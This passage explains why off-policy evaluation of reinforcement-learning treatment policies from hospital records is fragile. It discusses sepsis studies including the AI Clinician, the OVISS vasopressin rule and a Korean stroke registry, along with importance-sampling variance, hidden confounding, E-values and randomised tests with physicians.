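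In the example of the robot with two gaits, the usual estimator applied to the source log gives 9 for a policy that always uses the fast gait, which is the correct value on the dry floor. Multiplying each upright crossing by its dynamics ratio, $0.5/0.9$, would give 5, the correct value on the slippery floor.

In a hospital, those ratios would have to be estimated from target records, and errors in them multiply. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight after 18 steps is 5.6 times too large. Evaluating the policy directly on the target records avoids these ratios. Fitted Q-evaluation, which learns Q-values for a fixed policy with Bellman backups, also depends on the source dynamics because it takes every next state from the log.

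Hidden confounding also affects the estimate. In Hospital A's records, half the patients went without the drug, so the evaluation of a policy that never gives it assigns each of them a weight of 2. The estimated recovery rate is 76%, the same as the mistaken policy predicts, so the evaluation repeats the error made in training.

### Few patients match for long

Importance sampling also needs patients whose doctors happened to follow the new policy. Suppose clinicians choose the one action the policy recommends 30% of the time, independently at each step. Of 20,000 patients, about $20{,}000 \times 0.3^5 \approx 49$ would match the policy for five steps. For ten steps, the expected number is about 0.1.

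Each of the 49 matching patients gets a weight of about 412, and everyone else gets zero. If 20% of such patients die, a death rate estimated from 49 of them has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, which could hide any realistic improvement in treatment.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes this problem in terms of a small effective sample size. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the total weight, which reduces variance but introduces some bias. Doubly robust methods add predictions from a model but still need enough patients with substantial weights. In Rhee's stroke study, the effective sample was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94, even though each patient had only two decision steps.

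### The AI Clinician and its critics

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) made this kind of research widely known. The researchers trained the AI Clinician on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston. They grouped patients' conditions into 750 states and doses of fluid and vasopressor into 25 actions, with one decision every four hours for up to 72 hours. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death.

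They built 500 models and used WIS on the remaining Boston records to choose one. They then tested the chosen policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other US intensive care units, where its estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' policy. The AI policy recommended less fluid than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% in practice. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

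The estimated value of 84.5 seems too high. With these rewards, it implies a death rate of at most about 8%, while the actual rate in those units was 16.4%. Halving deaths by changing the doses of two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, especially since the same paper describes 10 to 15 years of failed attempts to find new sepsis treatments.

In the WIS calculation, a policy that recommends only one action at each step gives zero weight to any patient whose doctor ever chose differently, so the researchers let it choose other actions 1% of the time. If the other 24 actions share that 1% equally, one disagreement still cuts a patient's weight by a factor of more than 2,000. Patients' records in the Boston data averaged 14 steps.

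Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, challenged the results partly because a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the clinicians under the same evaluation. That policy would be dangerous for patients in shock, so its high score suggests that the estimate favours policies that match how healthier patients were treated.

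In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that WIS evaluates the no-drug policy on the healthiest patients. They argued that this does not apply to the AI policy, which recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. They also noted that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors.

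The reply weakens the attempted replication but not the objection to WIS. If the state captured severity and the data included enough sick patients who went untreated, the weights would correct for the better health of untreated patients. They did not do so for the no-drug policy, so the state missed severity, the data included too few such patients, or both. The AI policy tends to recommend vasopressors, which rules out this form of selection, but its estimate could still give more weight to patients who were healthier in other ways.

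The defenders also restricted the policy to treatments that doctors had used fairly often, which makes bizarre recommendations less likely. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But in the other 237, they had chosen it so rarely that there is little evidence about what would happen if every doctor followed the recommendation.

As further support, Komorowski and colleagues used the learned dynamics to simulate patients under the clinicians' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, almost the same as the actual 22.5%. This test cannot detect hidden confounding, because the resulting errors appear only when the policy changes. Hospital A's misleading records also reproduce its overall recovery rate exactly, since half the patients received the drug and $0.5 \times 63 + 0.5 \times 76 = 69.5$.

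*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tested four modern forms of importance sampling on sepsis data and concluded that all four were unreliable for that problem. In 2019, the AI Clinician's designers published guidelines for the field with Gottesman and colleagues. According to Rhee, those guidelines identify seven pitfalls, including unsuitable evaluation methods and too little analysis of confounding. Komorowski and colleagues described their AI Clinician as a proof of concept, far from ready to direct treatment, and called for prospective tests.

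### From the United States to Amsterdam

Most hospitals lack the data to train their own policy and would have to use one trained elsewhere. Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020) tested such a transfer in *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*. They trained a deep Q-learning policy for sepsis on the US MIMIC database and evaluated it on AmsterdamUMCdb, a Dutch intensive care database.

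The policy scored higher than the physicians in off-policy evaluation on both databases, although the patients and their treatment differed markedly between the two. Like the AI Clinician, it used more vasopressor and less fluid than the physicians did. Across the phases of sepsis, it recommended more intensive treatment as patients became sicker.

The result is evidence that a transferred policy can keep an estimated advantage over local practice, but it does not measure how much performance the policy lost in the transfer. To measure that, researchers would need to train a second policy on Dutch records and evaluate both policies on separate Dutch patients. The difference in performance would estimate the avoidable loss, although confounding in the Dutch records could still distort the estimate.

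In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, Hassouni and colleagues (2024) wrote that decision support at the bedside was still far from reality and that trust and safety were major obstacles.

### When to start vasopressin

OVISS has a simpler action, deciding each hour whether to start vasopressin, and a broader external test. It trained a rule on the California records, using a reward that combined survival, blood pressure, lactate, norepinephrine dose and an organ failure score. In the three external datasets, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The rule also recommended starting the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors did.

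On data from other hospitals, the WIS estimate of the rule's average reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians', with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. On 628 California patients held back from training, the estimated difference was 15, with an interval of −48 to 129. The other hospitals provided the clearest evidence of an advantage because their larger datasets gave more precise estimates.

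The rule would have started vasopressin in 8,884 of the external patients, but at most 338 of them (under 4%) received the drug in the recommended hour. The researchers therefore also compared death rates by whether care agreed with the rule in each hour, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Agreement was associated with 19% lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

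The defenders have a reasonable case, because the association was consistent across the external datasets and three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, did worse than the clinicians' decisions. A subgroup analysis of VASST, a previous randomised trial, also suggested that vasopressin may help more in less severe shock, which fits with starting it earlier.

But severity is an obvious alternative explanation. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, reported higher mortality among patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels, and attributed survival mainly to how sick patients were at that point rather than to the exact timing. OVISS adjusted for norepinephrine dose and lactate, but not for anything else doctors could see at the bedside.

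Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain their result, a quantity called the E-value. Because death was common, the odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of roughly $\sqrt{1/0.81} = 1.11$ in the harmful direction, and

$$E = 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

An unrecorded variable would therefore have to change both the chance of following the rule and the risk by a factor of about 1.46, in the directions that produce the bias, to explain away the result entirely. A factor of about 1.27 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Neither factor is very large for something like a delay in controlling the infection.

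The result also depended on the researchers' choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer significant. It was also not significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. When the researchers added hospital and unit characteristics in the Pittsburgh data, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval of 0.75 to 1.01.

*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs, and describes the OVISS benefit as larger than expected. The two results do not necessarily conflict. The OVISS risk ratio is about 0.90 by the approximation used for the E-value, which is within the trials' interval, and the trials did not test the OVISS rule for when to start vasopressin. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation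 for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care physician Natalie Achamallah cautioned that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### A gain that faded

Rhee's stroke study shows how easily an apparent improvement can arise. It used a registry from 20 South Korean hospitals to train several offline methods, mainly CQL, to choose drugs that prevent further clots. The reward depended mostly on disability three months later.

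Fitted Q-evaluation initially favoured the learned policy by 0.0069 ($p = 0.048$). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the difference to 0.0101 ($p = 0.0002$), with an approximate E-value of 18. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and subtracted the prediction from the reward. This reduced the difference to 0.0033, which was no longer significant. Adjusting the deterioration penalty in the same way gave a difference of 0.0025.

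Rhee concludes that the original reward mainly captured how ill patients were at the start, but other explanations are possible. Subtracting a number that depends only on a patient's initial condition cannot by itself change the true difference between two policies, because both begin with the same patients. But the adjusted reward also left out the original's extra penalty for death and its bonus for a good recovery, which can change that difference. The drop could come from this omission, from estimation error or from differences between the policies trained on each reward. Whatever the cause, the original gain was not robust, despite the high E-value.

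The evaluation method mattered even more than the reward. Reading the policy's value from the Q-values it learned in training gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

### What external validation can support

An evaluation on another hospital's records uses that hospital's dynamics. When the AI Clinician's designers applied WIS to the 128 other units, the estimate was for those units, not Boston. The same is true of the Dutch records and the external OVISS data. If the records include the important causes and enough patients match the policy, a good result is evidence that the policy would work in those hospitals under the practices of that period, but much weaker evidence that it would work in a hospital that supplied no data.

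A policy that succeeds in many hospitals is also less likely to be merely exploiting the habits of one. This supports the defenders' case, particularly when protocols differ as much as they do in OVISS. But doctors everywhere tend to treat sicker patients more intensively. This can bias every dataset, so agreement between hospitals does not rule out such a bias.

The studies of transfer above did not measure a drop in performance at the new hospitals, but this is weak reassurance because a small effective sample could easily hide one. The reasons to expect a drop are the theory and the differences between hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, similarly warns that estimates may not carry over to other settings or to changing practice.

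One recent study did measure a drop, but between patient groups in the same database. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that ranks treatments by predicted mortality and does not use reinforcement learning. On 6,928 Boston patients, its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' decisions under WIS. When the range of reasonable treatments was wide, the recommendations scored 1.43 points lower than the clinicians' decisions, a relative drop of 4.83 points ($p = 0.026$).

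These figures imply an advantage of about 3.4 points in the other cases. If both estimates held elsewhere, the average advantage would disappear in a hospital where about 70% of cases were difficult. A change in patient mix could therefore remove the benefit even if individual patients responded as before. However, the drop is estimated from old records and may be confounded.

### Tests with doctors and patients

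Sivaraman and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment with 228 US critical care physicians in late 2025. The physicians chose treatments for up to six difficult written cases, and a panel of five sepsis experts had rated every option in advance. The physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when shown a single recommended treatment. Always following the recommendation would have led to an optimal choice only 31.8% of the time.

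The improvement over unaided decisions was not statistically significant ($p = 0.077$), and the outcome was expert opinion, not survival. The experiment still shows a limitation of the retrospective evaluations, which estimate what would happen if doctors followed every recommendation. These physicians often turned poor advice into a similar but better plan. In practice, the doctor and system together would determine a patient's treatment, and old records contain no examples of these joint decisions.

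Other advice formats worked less well. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore get different results if they display its output differently.

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes VASSPR, a randomised trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that addresses part of the vasopressin question. Hospitals switch between recommending adding vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and recommending waiting until they reach 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

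Because chance determines which strategy is in force, unrecorded severity should not systematically favour either one. The trial can show whether an earlier start helps in those hospitals, but it does not test the OVISS rule, which adapts the timing to each patient. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in clinical settings before expanding it nationally. Randomising that introduction at several hospitals would make it possible to measure the rule's effect at each one.
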